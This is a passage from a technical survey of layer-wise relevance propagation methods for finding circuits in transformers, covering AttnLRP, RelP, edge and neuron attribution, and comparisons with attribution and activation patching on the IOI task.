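where the bias term $b_j$ is whatever the linear part fails to account for. It then divides the relevance of $A_j$ among the terms on the right in proportion to their size. The derivative is $A_j(1-A_j)$ for the position's own score and $-A_iA_j$ for any other, so adding up what score $i$ receives from all the weights gives

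$$R(t_i) = t_i\Big(R(A_i) - A_i\sum_j R(A_j)\Big).$$

The first score in the example gets a relevance of 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.25) = 0.62, and the second gets 0. The two weights had a total relevance of 1.25, so the bias terms absorb the remaining 0.63, which is a quarter of the head's output. AttnLRP doesn't pass that 0.63 further back.

Achtibat and colleagues defend the loss of relevance by pointing out that softmax has something like a built-in bias. If all the scores are zero, it still gives each of $N$ positions a weight of $1/N$, which can't be attributed to any score. They regard the relevance absorbed by this bias as preserved, just as Bach and colleagues treated a bias as one more neuron. But the total that reaches the embeddings is smaller than the logit, so AttnLRP conserves relevance only if one also counts the relevance absorbed by the softmax.

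Three earlier methods passed all of the relevance to the scores. One spread the bias's relevance evenly over them, and two passed each weight's relevance unchanged to its own score. Both approaches can break down numerically. In the example, either would give the second score nonzero relevance even though that score is 0. The rule for the query-key product would then divide that relevance by 0 plus a tiny $\epsilon$. On one question about Mount Everest, Achtibat and colleagues found that these variants gave Llama 2 7B's input tokens relevances as large as $10^{15}$, whereas those from AttnLRP and frozen attention stayed between −4 and 4. Frozen attention assigned a lot of relevance to the start-of-text token, and AttnLRP assigned the most to the token with the right answer, though this is a single prompt.

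AttnLRP is closer to the ordinary gradient than its derivation suggests. If we write the relevance of each attention weight as $A_i\rho_i$ and substitute this into the softmax rule, the coefficient of score $i$ is $A_i(\rho_i - \sum_j A_j\rho_j)$, which is what backpropagation computes for softmax. The two methods differ only at attention's two matrix products. Ignoring $\epsilon$, AttnLRP halves the gradient at each product, so values get half of it, and queries and keys get a quarter because their path crosses both products.

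AttnLRP therefore does not fix saturation. Suppose the first score were 6 instead of 1.10, so that its weight was 0.998 and the head's output was 3.99. AttnLRP would send half of this output to the values. Of the other half, only 0.04 would get through the softmax, and the bias would absorb the remaining 1.95. Heads that attend sharply to one position thus lose almost half of their relevance, and the queries and keys that produce this sharp attention get almost none.

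### Leaving the gradient in place

The simplest option is to let the backward pass take the ordinary gradient through softmax and both products, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues do in RelP. Attention layers then don't conserve relevance. In the toy head, the total is 4.97 for an output of 2.5. But RelP is meant to predict the effects of interventions, so the table compares the three treatments on that. It shows how far the toy head's output falls when we set parts of the head to zero, and what each treatment predicts.

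| | First value set to 0 | Query set to 0 | All queries, keys and values set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual drop | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Frozen weights | 3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 0.31 | 1.87 |
| Ordinary gradient | 3 | 1.24 | 4.97 |

The gradient predicts the effect of changing one input well, but it does badly when all the inputs change at once. Freezing the attention weights gives exact predictions for changes to the value and for complete removal, but misses the effect of changing the query. AttnLRP's predictions are too small in every case.

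AttnLRP can distort a circuit search's ranking of components because its predictions are too small by a factor that varies between paths. A path through the values of five heads loses half of its score at each head and keeps 1/32, while a path along the residual stream loses nothing. Plain gradients cause the opposite problem in gated MLPs, where they inflate scores. But patching an early component usually changes queries, keys and values together, and the gradient may then overestimate the effect.

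A head with two positions can't show which error matters more in a real model. AttnLRP scored higher than frozen attention in Achtibat and colleagues' tests on input tokens. But in Llama 2, their frozen baseline also blocked one of the two paths through each gated MLP, so the different treatment of attention may not explain the whole gap. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares LRP with the effect of leaving one part out, and *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) proposes another way to attribute outputs to components.

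### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers need a separate signal for position. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the dot product of a query and a key depends on the distance between their tokens.

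Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier LRP methods for transformers ignored positional encoding and so lost relevance. Suppose a coordinate of GPT-2's first residual stream vector is the sum of 3 from the token and 1 from the position, and has a relevance of 4. The 0-rule assigns a relevance of 3 to the token and 1 to the position, so an explanation that lists only tokens omits the 1. In three sizes of the image classifier DeiT, positions received 17%, 22% and 9% of all relevance.

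To fix this, they treat each input as a token together with its positions. For encodings added at the input, they use the split just described. Rotary encoding needs extra steps because it acts in every layer. In each layer, the rotated query is the product of a rotation matrix and the original query, and the method gives the rotation a share of the product's relevance. It does the same for keys, collects these shares separately for each layer, and finally adds the positive ones to the token's own positive relevance.

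To show that the omission can matter, Bakish and colleagues construct a one-layer model with ALiBi, a positional encoding that adds a distance term to each attention score. All the query, key and value weights are zero, and every value is the same constant. The output then depends only on position, and existing rules give every token zero relevance. Bakish and colleagues call this unfaithful, but whether it is depends on what one wants to explain. Zero is the right answer to a question about the tokens' content, because content makes no difference in this model.

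The method was tested by masking input tokens in order of relevance. When Llama 2 7B classified film reviews, one measure of error was 6.52 with the new method, down from 7.63 with AttnLRP. For next-word prediction with Llama 3 8B, the same measure improved by only about 3%. On the film reviews, positional relevance alone scored 6.79, which was better than AttnLRP's relevance for the tokens.

That last result is weaker evidence for the importance of position than it looks. The rule for products gives the rotation as much relevance as the query it rotates, whether or not the rotation changed anything. So a position whose token matters for its content will also get high positional relevance. The conservation proof assumes that the underlying rules conserve relevance, which AttnLRP's softmax rule doesn't strictly do, and it doesn't cover the last step, where the method discards negative shares.

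For RelP, the missing relevance is mostly harmless. In a pair like the IOI sentences, every token keeps its position, so the position vectors and rotations are the same in both prompts and score zero. They could matter with a baseline of zero instead of a patch input, but a method with frozen attention would still assign no relevance to rotary encodings, since these act only on queries and keys.

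### Two methods called RelP

The main text of *RelP* lists the frozen-attention rule among its rules for transformers and explains how it preserves conservation. According to an appendix, however, the experiments used no attention-specific rule, and a table there marks this one as unused for all four model families. Arora and colleagues do freeze the attention weights. They developed their method concurrently with Rezaei Jafari and colleagues and kept the name RelP for simplicity, so the name now refers to two different backward passes.

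| Study | Method | What it mainly scores | Treatment of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| *XAI for Transformers* | LRP | input tokens | weights frozen |
| Achtibat and colleagues | AttnLRP | input tokens and neurons | products halved, softmax linearised with a bias term |
| Bakish and colleagues | PA-LRP | input tokens and their positions | as in AttnLRP, with added shares for position |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | RelP | residual stream, attention and MLP outputs, SAE features | ordinary gradient |
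| Arora and colleagues | RelP | MLP neurons | weights frozen |

Arora and colleagues' proof of conservation covers only their own version of LRP. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' version treats attention exactly as AtP does, so any gains over AtP must come from how it handles normalisation, activation functions and, in models that have them, gates. It also has the same problem as AtP with saturated softmax. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report smaller gains for attention outputs than for MLP outputs and the residual stream, and suggest that choosing the rules for attention more carefully might help.

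In Arora and colleagues' version, a neuron gets no credit for changing where a later head attends. Their tests can partly reveal such omissions because they evaluate each circuit on the original model, which computes attention weights normally. If the missing neurons matter enough for the task, the circuit should score lower on faithfulness.

The choice of whether to freeze attention would matter most in a search over edges. Of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, 20,880 end in the query or key of a head. With frozen attention, all of these would score zero, including the edges from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries.

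## From a component's relevance to an edge score

LRP scores an attention head or an MLP by running the backward pass only as far as that component and summing the relevance of its output dimensions. If the output vector is $a$ and its propagation coefficients are $\rho$, the score is $\sum_i a_i \rho_i = a^{\top}\rho$.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues ranked heads this way in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), six years before RelP. They studied translation models whose encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, had 48 heads across six layers. They traced the logit of the most likely next token back to each encoder layer, summed the relevance within each head, and divided by the layer's total. They then averaged the results over all the tokens the model generated for a development set. In every layer, a few heads received much more relevance than the rest.

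To check the ranking, they trained the models to switch off as many heads as possible without translating worse. Removing 38 of the English–Russian model's 48 encoder heads lowered its score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 0.15. Heads with recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object, tended to be pruned last, and these were largely the heads that LRP had ranked highly. This check is indirect because the encoder kept training during pruning and some functions moved from one head to another, so a head that remained didn't necessarily have the right score originally.

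Circuit finding needs two changes to this recipe. The first is to stop dividing scores by the layer's total, because that gives a head with 40% of its layer's relevance the same score however much the layer matters, so scores from different layers can't be compared. The second is to replace the rule for products, which divided relevance in proportion to the factors. That rule gives 2.4 and 3.6 for 2 × 3 = 6, but −48 and 36 for 4 × (−3) = −12. The half rule splits relevance equally between the two factors, which gives −6 and −6 in the second case.

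### Paired and unpaired scores

RelP, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues define it, multiplies the coefficient by the change in activation between two prompts:

$$\hat{c}_{\text{RelP}}(n) = \mathbb{E}\big[(n(x_{\text{patch}}) - n(x_{\text{orig}}))^{\top} \rho_n(x_{\text{orig}})\big].$$

This is the AtP formula with $\rho_n$ in place of the gradient. For a whole head or MLP, the dot product again sums over dimensions, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. This is desirable here because activation patching replaces the whole vector at once.

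Arora and colleagues also use an unpaired version, which needs no patch input. It replaces the patch activation with zero and reverses the sign, so that a positive score means support for the answer:

$$R(n) = n(x_{\text{orig}})^{\top} \rho_n(x_{\text{orig}}).$$

This is ordinary relevance. It was introduced because many behaviours have no obvious altered prompt. Swapping a name in an IOI sentence is easy, but it is much less clear what the patch input should be for a paragraph of medical advice.

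The unpaired score estimates how much of the output depends on a component at all, while the paired score estimates how much the component contributes to the difference between the prompts. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on the original input and 1.9 on the patch input, with a coefficient of 0.5. Its unpaired score is 1.0, which could be a large part of the logit difference. Its paired score is only −0.05, because the neuron does almost the same thing on both prompts. Circuits built from unpaired scores will therefore include components that the model uses for almost any sentence.

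This affects how one should test an unpaired circuit. A neuron whose activation is always 5 may have high relevance, but replacing it with its dataset mean changes nothing. Arora and colleagues tested their unpaired circuits with both mean and zero ablation. Zero ablation is riskier but matches the score's baseline more closely. One could instead subtract each neuron's mean activation before multiplying by the coefficient, which would make the score consistent with mean ablation.

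Papers also differ in the direction of patching. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, run the backward pass on the altered prompt and estimate the effect of patching in activations from the original. Switching direction can change how edges rank as well as the sign of their scores, because the coefficients depend on the prompt. With frozen attention, relevance follows the attention pattern of the altered prompt, so if the name movers attend to a different name there, relevance goes to a different position.

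### Edges between heads and MLPs

EAP scores an edge by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. For RelP, one puts the coefficient at the receiver's input in place of that gradient:

$$\hat{c}_{\text{RelP}}(u \to v) = (z_u^{\text{patch}} - z_u^{\text{orig}})^{\top} \rho_v^{\text{in}}(x_{\text{orig}}).$$

$\rho_v^{\text{in}}$ is the coefficient at $v$'s output passed back through $v$ alone, including the normalisation in front of $v$. It must exclude contributions that reach the same point of the residual stream through other components. A head has three such coefficients, one each for its query, key and value. With frozen attention, the query and key coefficients are zero.

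The edge scores fit together with the component scores. The output of $u$ enters the input of every later component as one term of a sum, so its own coefficient is the sum of the coefficients at all those inputs:

$$\rho_u = \sum_{v} \rho_v^{\text{in}}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \hat{c}_{\text{RelP}}(u) = \sum_v \hat{c}_{\text{RelP}}(u \to v).$$

A component's score is thus the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges. Suppose a head's output changes by (0, −2) between the prompts and only an MLP and the logits come after it. With coefficients of (0.3, 0.4) at the MLP's input and (0.5, −0.1) at the logits, the two edges score −0.8 and 0.2, and the head scores −0.6. If the second edge had scored 0.8, the head would have scored zero despite having two important edges. A search over components would miss such a head, but an edge search can find it. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes how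 to avoid this cancellation in EAP by scoring each unit by the sum of the absolute scores of its edges.

A similar relation holds for incoming edges in the unpaired version. If the rules conserve relevance across $v$, the scores of all edges into $v$ add up to $v$'s own relevance. This doesn't carry over to the paired version, which the conservation proof doesn't cover.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues scored only components and SAE features. Arora and colleagues scored edges between heads and MLPs by adding RelP to the MIB benchmark's EAP code. They changed only how the code computes gradients, so RelP needs about as much compute as EAP.

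### Edges between neurons

For individual MLP neurons, Arora and colleagues start a separate backward pass at the receiving neuron $t$ and measure how much of its activation comes from an earlier neuron $s$:

$$\text{RelP}_{s \to t}(x) = v_s(x)\,\frac{\partial v_t^{\text{replacement}}(x)}{\partial v_s^{\text{replacement}}(x)}.$$

Here $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the two activations, and the derivative comes from the replacement model. This number is in units of $t$'s activation, so it says nothing about whether $t$ matters for the answer. They therefore rescale it by $t$'s relevance and call the result the attribution flow:

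$$\text{Flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{\text{RelP}_{s \to t}(x)}{v_t(x)}\,\text{RelP}_t(x).$$

The fraction is the share of $t$'s activation that comes from $s$, and the flow is the same share of $t$'s relevance.

Dividing by the activation of $t$ also corrects the sign of the score. Neurons in gated MLPs often have negative activations, and a negative activation can support the answer if the neuron's output weights point away from it. Suppose $t$ has an activation of −2 and a relevance of 1.2. If $s$ accounts for −1.5 of the −2, the raw score is negative, which wrongly suggests that $s$ opposes the answer. The flow is (−1.5 / −2) × 1.2 = 0.9, which is positive and correctly shows that $s$ supports the answer.

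Since $\text{RelP}_t = v_t\,\rho_t$, the activation $v_t$ cancels:

$$\text{Flow}_{s \to t} = v_s\,\frac{\partial v_t^{\text{replacement}}}{\partial v_s^{\text{replacement}}}\,\rho_t.$$

The last two factors are $t$'s coefficient passed back to $s$, so the flow has the same form as the edge score for heads and MLPs, with a baseline of zero. A neuron with an activation close to zero is therefore not a problem in principle, although code that actually divides by $v_t$ might still need a safeguard.

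Unlike the earlier graph, the neuron graph does not treat attention heads as nodes. A flow can go straight along the residual stream, or it can pass through one or more heads with frozen attention weights to another token position. These longer-range connections are common. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the interpretation of such graphs. Its researchers traced neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct back to the input tokens and found that the eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers.

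The graph can therefore show that a neuron at "Dallas" feeds one at the end of the prompt without showing which head moved the information. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses interventions to fill this gap for number agreement. It finds important heads by testing whether each is necessary and sufficient, then scores neurons with RelP. It then assigns each neuron to one head, several or none, using a variant of path patching, which patches along chosen paths.

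### Direct and total effect

A neuron can influence a later one both directly and through neurons in between. Suppose neuron $s$ has an activation of 2 and another input $o$ has a value of 1. Let neurons $m$ and $t$ and the logit be

$$m = 0.5s + o = 2, \qquad t = s + 2m = 6, \qquad \text{logit} = 0.5t = 3.$$

All the relevance passes through $t$, so $t$'s relevance is 3 and its coefficient is 0.5.

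An ordinary backward pass from $t$ goes through $m$ and on to $s$, so the derivative of $t$ with respect to $s$ is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, and the flow from $s$ is 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2. The flow from $m$ is also 2. The two flows sum to 4, although $t$ has only 3 units of relevance, because both include the 1 unit carried by the path from $s$ through $m$. The input $o$ would also get a flow of 1 into $t$, even though it has no direct connection to $t$.

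Arora and colleagues avoid this by stopping the gradient at the MLPs in between. The backward pass from $t$ still reaches $m$ but treats it as a constant, which cuts the path from $m$ to $s$. The derivative of $t$ with respect to $s$ is now 1, so the flow from $s$ to $t$ is 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1. Adding the flow of 2 from $m$ gives 3. Another backward pass, from $m$, splits its 2 units into 1 from $s$ and 1 from $o$. In the finished graph, $s$ sends out 2 units and $o$ sends out 1, which add up to the logit.

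Both numbers for $s$ are correct predictions, but for different interventions. Setting $s$ to zero everywhere lowers $m$ to 1 and $t$ to 2, so the logit falls from 3 to 1. This drop of 2 is the total effect, the right measure for predicting what happens if the neuron is removed. Setting $s$ to zero only in the sum that $t$ receives lowers $t$ to 4 and the logit to 2. This drop of 1 is the direct effect. A graph needs direct effects because its chains of edges already represent the indirect ones. Arora and colleagues also got better circuits with direct effects than with total effects.

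### The full procedure

Putting these pieces together, one finds a circuit with LRP as follows.

1. **Choose the score to trace.** The logit difference works when there is a natural wrong answer. Otherwise, Arora and colleagues trace the sum of the five largest next-token logits. This step takes no compute.
2. **Run the model forward** on the original input and store the activations. The paired version needs a second forward pass on the patch input.
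3. **Run the modified backward pass** from the chosen score. One pass gives the coefficients of all components.
4. **Score the components** by multiplying each coefficient by the activation or its change, then average over prompts if the circuit is for a whole task. This takes a single multiplication per neuron, or a dot product per head or MLP, and is very cheap next to the passes themselves.
5. **Filter the components.** Neuron circuits need this step, whereas heads and MLPs are usually few enough to keep. The cost is that of sorting the scores.
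6. **Score the edges.** For heads and MLPs, this takes one dot product per edge and no further passes. For neurons, it takes one backward pass for each receiving neuron.
7. **Apply a threshold.** Keep the edges with the largest absolute scores and remove any neuron that has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges. This is again only sorting.
8. **Validate by intervention on the original model.** Ablating everything outside the circuit takes one forward pass per prompt for each circuit size. Patching the edges one at a time takes one pass per edge and prompt, so it is practical only for a short list.

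If the score in the first step is KL divergence, RelP's scores are all zero, as AtP's are. This is because the gradient at the logits is zero and the LRP rules don't change it. EAP-IG can use KL divergence because it also takes gradients elsewhere on the path, and *Thinking Sparks!*, discussed below, typically uses the two together. But KL divergence rises with any change in the output distribution, and *Beyond Patching* warns that it can't separate edges that help the right answer from edges that hurt it. If the score is a sum of logits, a component that raises all the logits equally gets relevance even though it doesn't change any probability.

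The later steps are much the same in gradient-based work. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) studies how attention heads change when a model is trained for reasoning. It ranks edges with EAP-IG, keeps the top ones, removes isolated nodes and ablates the other edges to check that the model can still do the task. RelP and EAP circuits differ mostly because of step 3.

Neuron circuits need the filter because models have so many neurons. Li and Subramani's models have 234 to 1,188 heads and MLPs, but 229,376 to 350,208 neurons. Even 229,376 neurons form about 26 billion pairs, without counting token positions separately. Arora and colleagues test edges only among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which leaves at most about 500,000 pairs.

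The number of passes also falls, because one backward pass from a neuron gives its flows from all earlier neurons at once. Compute therefore grows with the number of receiving neurons rather than the number of pairs. That still means up to 1,000 backward passes per prompt, compared with one for all edges between heads and MLPs. More passes are needed when heads are not nodes, because the backward pass then has to carry each neuron's signal through the attention layers. When heads are nodes, nothing lies between the two ends of an edge, so a dot product is enough. Arora and colleagues run the backward passes one after another and acknowledge that this leaves much of the hardware idle.

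Filtering can also lose important neurons. A neuron whose outgoing edges cancel gets a low score in step 4 and never reaches step 6, which would have shown the edges separately. For tracing single prompts, Arora and colleagues instead keep neurons whose relevance is at least 0.5% of the traced score. As written, this condition has no absolute value, so it removes neurons that push against the answer, however strongly. Such neurons could be important in an analysis of a model's mistakes, which would therefore need a threshold on the absolute score.

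### Attribution graphs with trained features

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe a closely related construction, the attribution graph, in *Circuit Tracing*. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation denominators, which makes the computation between MLPs linear. But they replace the MLPs with transcoders, networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output using a few active features from a large dictionary. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones.

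The replacement makes edges simpler to compute. An edge ends at a feature's input, before the activation function, and everything between the two features is linear once the attention weights are fixed. The edge score is the sending feature's activation times a single linear weight, so the identity rule and the half rule are not needed. The scores measure direct effects, because every MLP in between has been split into features that are separate nodes.

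SAEs and transcoders have to be trained. Li and Subramani used SAEs for only one of their five main models, partly because the other four would have needed 108 trained dictionaries, one per layer. Transcoders also reproduce the MLPs imperfectly. Attribution graphs represent the difference with error nodes, which have no incoming edges, so any influence that passes through an error node can't be traced further back. RelP's replacement model has exactly the same forward pass as the original model, so it has no error nodes.

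The argument for transcoders is that their features should be easier to interpret than neurons. Arora and colleagues object that *Circuit Tracing* never applies its gradient-based tracing to neurons. The paper includes a comparison with neurons, but selects them by activation size, which ignores their effect on the output. Without tracing neurons the same way, one can't tell how much of the graphs' quality comes from the features and how much from the tracing.

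Neither construction explains why a head attends where it does, because both leave out the edges into queries and keys.

### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, build a graph without any backward pass. Their nodes are the residual stream vectors at each position and depth, and their edges are the terms that attention heads, MLPs and the residual connection add to form the next vector. They hold attention weights constant, as in the frozen rule, and linearise the normalisation. If $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, the importance of $z_j$ is its proximity to the sum,

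$$\max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\; 0\big),$$

divided by the total proximity of all the terms. Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. The algorithm starts at the last vector before the prediction, keeps the incoming edges whose importance exceeds a threshold, and repeats this at every vector it reaches.

One forward pass provides everything the method needs. For 50 IOI prompts, it took 5 seconds, compared with a reported 8 minutes for ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits by patching edges. EAP and RelP are also much faster than patching, so speed alone is not a strong reason to choose this method over them.

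The main weakness of importance is that it doesn't depend on the answer. For example, $z_1 = (3, 0)$ and $z_2 = (0, 1)$ add up to $y = (3, 1)$. Their proximities are 3 and 1, so their importances are 0.75 and 0.25. But if the logit depends only on the second coordinate, $z_2$ supplies all of it, and LRP would assign a relevance of 0 to $z_1$ and 1 to $z_2$. Importance also can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether a term raises or lowers the right answer's logit.

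On IOI, the routes in GPT-2 small contained most of the heads that Wang and colleagues had found by patching, but also several heads that were active on nearly every prompt. These general heads disappeared from the routes when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the activity on sentences with three different names. Unpaired RelP is likely to have a milder form of the same problem, since it requires a component to affect the traced score.

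Ferrando and Voita also use their method to argue that patching is fragile. In their example, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Earlier work used patch inputs whose first year ended in "01". On those inputs the same heads were still important in the routes, but changing the ending to "00" made some of them less important. Ferrando and Voita conclude that the results depend on a human choice of template.

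That is true of any paired method, including RelP, but the example doesn't show that patching with "01" fails. A head that moves "32" in one prompt and "01" in the other is equally important in both, but its output differs, and patching measures this difference.

### A single linear graph

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, propose a graph that includes the edges into queries and keys. They describe both attention and MLPs as computing scores, turning the scores into weights, and using these weights to output a weighted sum of values. In attention the values come from other positions, and in an MLP they are the neurons' output weights. Their algorithm, UNPACK, fixes the weights computed from the scores at their forward-pass values and sends credit for the answer backward without gradients. At an MLP, credit goes through each neuron to whatever produced its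 input. At an attention head, one third of the credit goes to each of the query, key and value.

With this split, UNPACK recovered the connections that frozen attention misses. Chen and colleagues started the trace at the name mover heads of GPT-2 small and ranked the earlier heads that feed their queries. Over 100 IOI prompts, S-inhibition heads had a median rank of 1 and appeared in every trace. For the name movers' keys, the S-inhibition heads had a median rank of 10 and appeared in only 48% of traces. This matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues found.

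The ranking left out layer 0, and some ranks got worse when Chen and colleagues put it back. To find the cause, they used control sentences in which no name repeats. In layers 2 to 6, heads from the known circuit appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the controls than on the original prompts, while components in layer 0 appeared about as often on both. Chen and colleagues compare the layer 0 components to a bias term that contributes to every prompt. As with information flow routes, a second set of prompts is needed to separate the task's components from the general ones.

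They also tested scores for how strongly one component acts on others, by removing a component's output from the inputs of all later attention layers or all later MLPs and measuring the loss of accuracy in predicting ordinary text. Within each layer, the average rank correlation between the score and this loss was between 0.72 and 0.96 for Pythia models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Because it measured predictions of ordinary text, the test is weak evidence about edges for a specific task. It also used about five components per layer, chosen to cover the full range of scores, which tends to make correlations higher than in a random sample.

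Chen and colleagues criticise LRP because different rules give different scores, with no principled way to choose between them. Their own method needs similar choices. The equal split among query, key and value doesn't follow from their assumptions, and sending all the credit to the value would bring the method close to frozen attention. They also put a lower limit on the denominator to keep shares from becoming very large when contributions nearly cancel. If two components contribute 5 and −4, their shares are 0.69 and −0.56, so about 86% of the credit is lost. They report that their results are stable across the settings they tried.

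A more basic difference from LRP is that, after the first step, UNPACK divides credit according to how much each term contributes to a component's whole output, regardless of which part of that output affects the answer. If the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 1) from the earlier example were the terms of such an output, they would get 90% and 10% of the credit, even if only the second coordinate mattered later. LRP's coefficients carry information about which part matters backward through every layer. For query and key edges, RelP with ordinary gradients through attention keeps both the direction and the connection, as long as the softmax isn't saturated.

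## Comparison with single interventions

RelP's scores estimate the effects of activation patching, so one can test them by patching components one at a time and comparing the results. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did this for IOI in eight models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They built 100 prompt pairs from templates and made each patch input by swapping the roles of the two names. In a model that does the task well, the swap should therefore reverse the sign of the logit difference. Hanna and colleagues' pairs instead use a third name, which brings the logit difference down to about zero. The swap is a bigger change and so probably a harder test for a linear estimate.

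Activation patching, AtP and RelP were each used to score the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. The AtP and RelP scores were compared with the activation patching effects using the Pearson correlation, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

| Model | MLP: AtP | MLP: RelP | Attention: AtP | Attention: RelP | Residual stream: AtP | Residual stream: RelP |
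|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
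| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP had a higher correlation than AtP in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was the attention outputs of GPT-2 small, where AtP reached 0.979 and RelP 0.962. The median gain from using RelP was 0.44 for MLP outputs, 0.21 for the residual stream and 0.02 for attention outputs.

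The most striking result is for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large, where the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. AtP's correlation can be near zero even if it estimates most MLPs accurately. Suppose five components have true effects of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a method estimates 6, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Only the first estimate is wrong, but the correlation is exactly 0. AtP's errors do seem to be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components account for 80% of AtP's error on GPT-2.

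In GPT-2 small, MLP 0 is probably one of the worst cases for linear estimates. Nanda found them unstable there because the layer works like an extension of the token embedding and everything later depends on it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' plots show that RelP comes much closer than AtP to the patching effect at MLP 0. The paper reports no correlation without this layer, so it is unclear how much of RelP's gain comes from MLP 0 alone.

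Pearson correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that are all half the true effects would get a correlation of 1. That is fine for ranking components, but the table doesn't show whether RelP can predict how far the logit difference would fall.

### Where the gains come from

The gains must come from normalisation, activation functions and gates, the only places where RelP differs from AtP in this experiment.

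Normalisation probably matters most for the residual stream, where Nanda attributed AtP's failures to the size of the activations and the nonlinearity of LayerNorm. In the earlier example, normalisation turns the vector (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8). If a patch replaces the vector with (5, 0), the normalised output becomes (1, 0), so its second component falls by 0.8. Freezing the denominator at 5 gives the correct change, −4 × 0.2 = −0.8, while the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.48.

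The frozen version is exact here because both vectors have the same length. This is encouraging for RelP, since the conservation proof doesn't cover differences between two prompts. The two prompts of an IOI pair contain the same words, so their residual stream vectors probably have similar lengths. RelP's advantage could be smaller with patch inputs that change these lengths a lot.

Replacing a whole MLP output can substantially change the inputs of many later neurons. For their activation functions, the identity rule's average slope is then often a better estimate than the gradient.

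The gated models fit this account less neatly. RelP's gains on MLP scores were smallest in Qwen2 and Gemma 2, at 0.26, 0.15 and 0.04, although one might expect them to be largest there because gradients count each gated product twice. But these three models had the largest gains for the residual stream. That makes some sense, because the score of a residual stream vector adds up paths that cross many gates and paths that cross none, and AtP inflates only the paths that cross gates. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied all the rules together, so we can't tell from their results how much each one contributed.

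RelP's gains on attention outputs were probably small because AtP left little room for improvement. AtP's correlation for these outputs was already at least 0.93 in five of the eight models. In GPT-2 large, where it was only 0.461, RelP raised it to 0.965 without any special rule for attention. The lack of such a rule can't fully explain the small gains, because it should also limit the scores for MLP outputs, whose coefficients depend on every later attention layer.

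Zhang and Wang had a theoretical reason to expect AtP to be accurate on IOI in GPT-2 and inaccurate in Pythia-410M. AtP's correlations for attention outputs fit this expectation, at 0.979 in GPT-2 small and 0.879 in Pythia-410M. For MLP outputs, however, the correlation was lower in GPT-2 small (0.195) than in Pythia-410M (0.501). This is probably because Zhang and Wang scored the neurons of these models individually. Replacing one neuron's value is a much smaller change than replacing the output of a whole MLP, so the linear estimate is less likely to be wrong.

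### What the IOI test leaves open

RelP did much worse on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, than on the other seven. Its correlations there, 0.549 to 0.622, mean that a linear fit to its scores explains only 30% to 39% of the variation in the patching effects. Its accuracy on the residual stream also fell with every increase in size within a model family, for example from 0.968 to 0.884 to 0.853 in GPT-2. Two or three sizes per family are weak evidence of a trend, but the decline is a concern because estimates that take little compute are most useful for models too big to patch exhaustively.

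The test covers a single task, and its three templates are almost identical apart from their first word. It also seems to have scored each layer's attention output as a whole. The known IOI circuit consists of individual heads, and two heads in the same layer can have opposite effects, so a good correlation for layers doesn't guarantee a good ranking of heads. The experiment also didn't test edge scores.

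The only baseline was plain AtP, although Kramár and colleagues had already developed an improved version, AtP*, with two changes. The first recomputes the softmax when scoring queries and keys, which would make no difference here because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues scored neither. The second, dropout in the backward pass, could have made the baseline stronger. It randomly removes some paths so that positive and negative effects no longer cancel. In the earlier example of a direct effect of +1.0 and an estimated indirect effect of −0.99, removing the indirect path would reveal a component that AtP scores at only 0.01.

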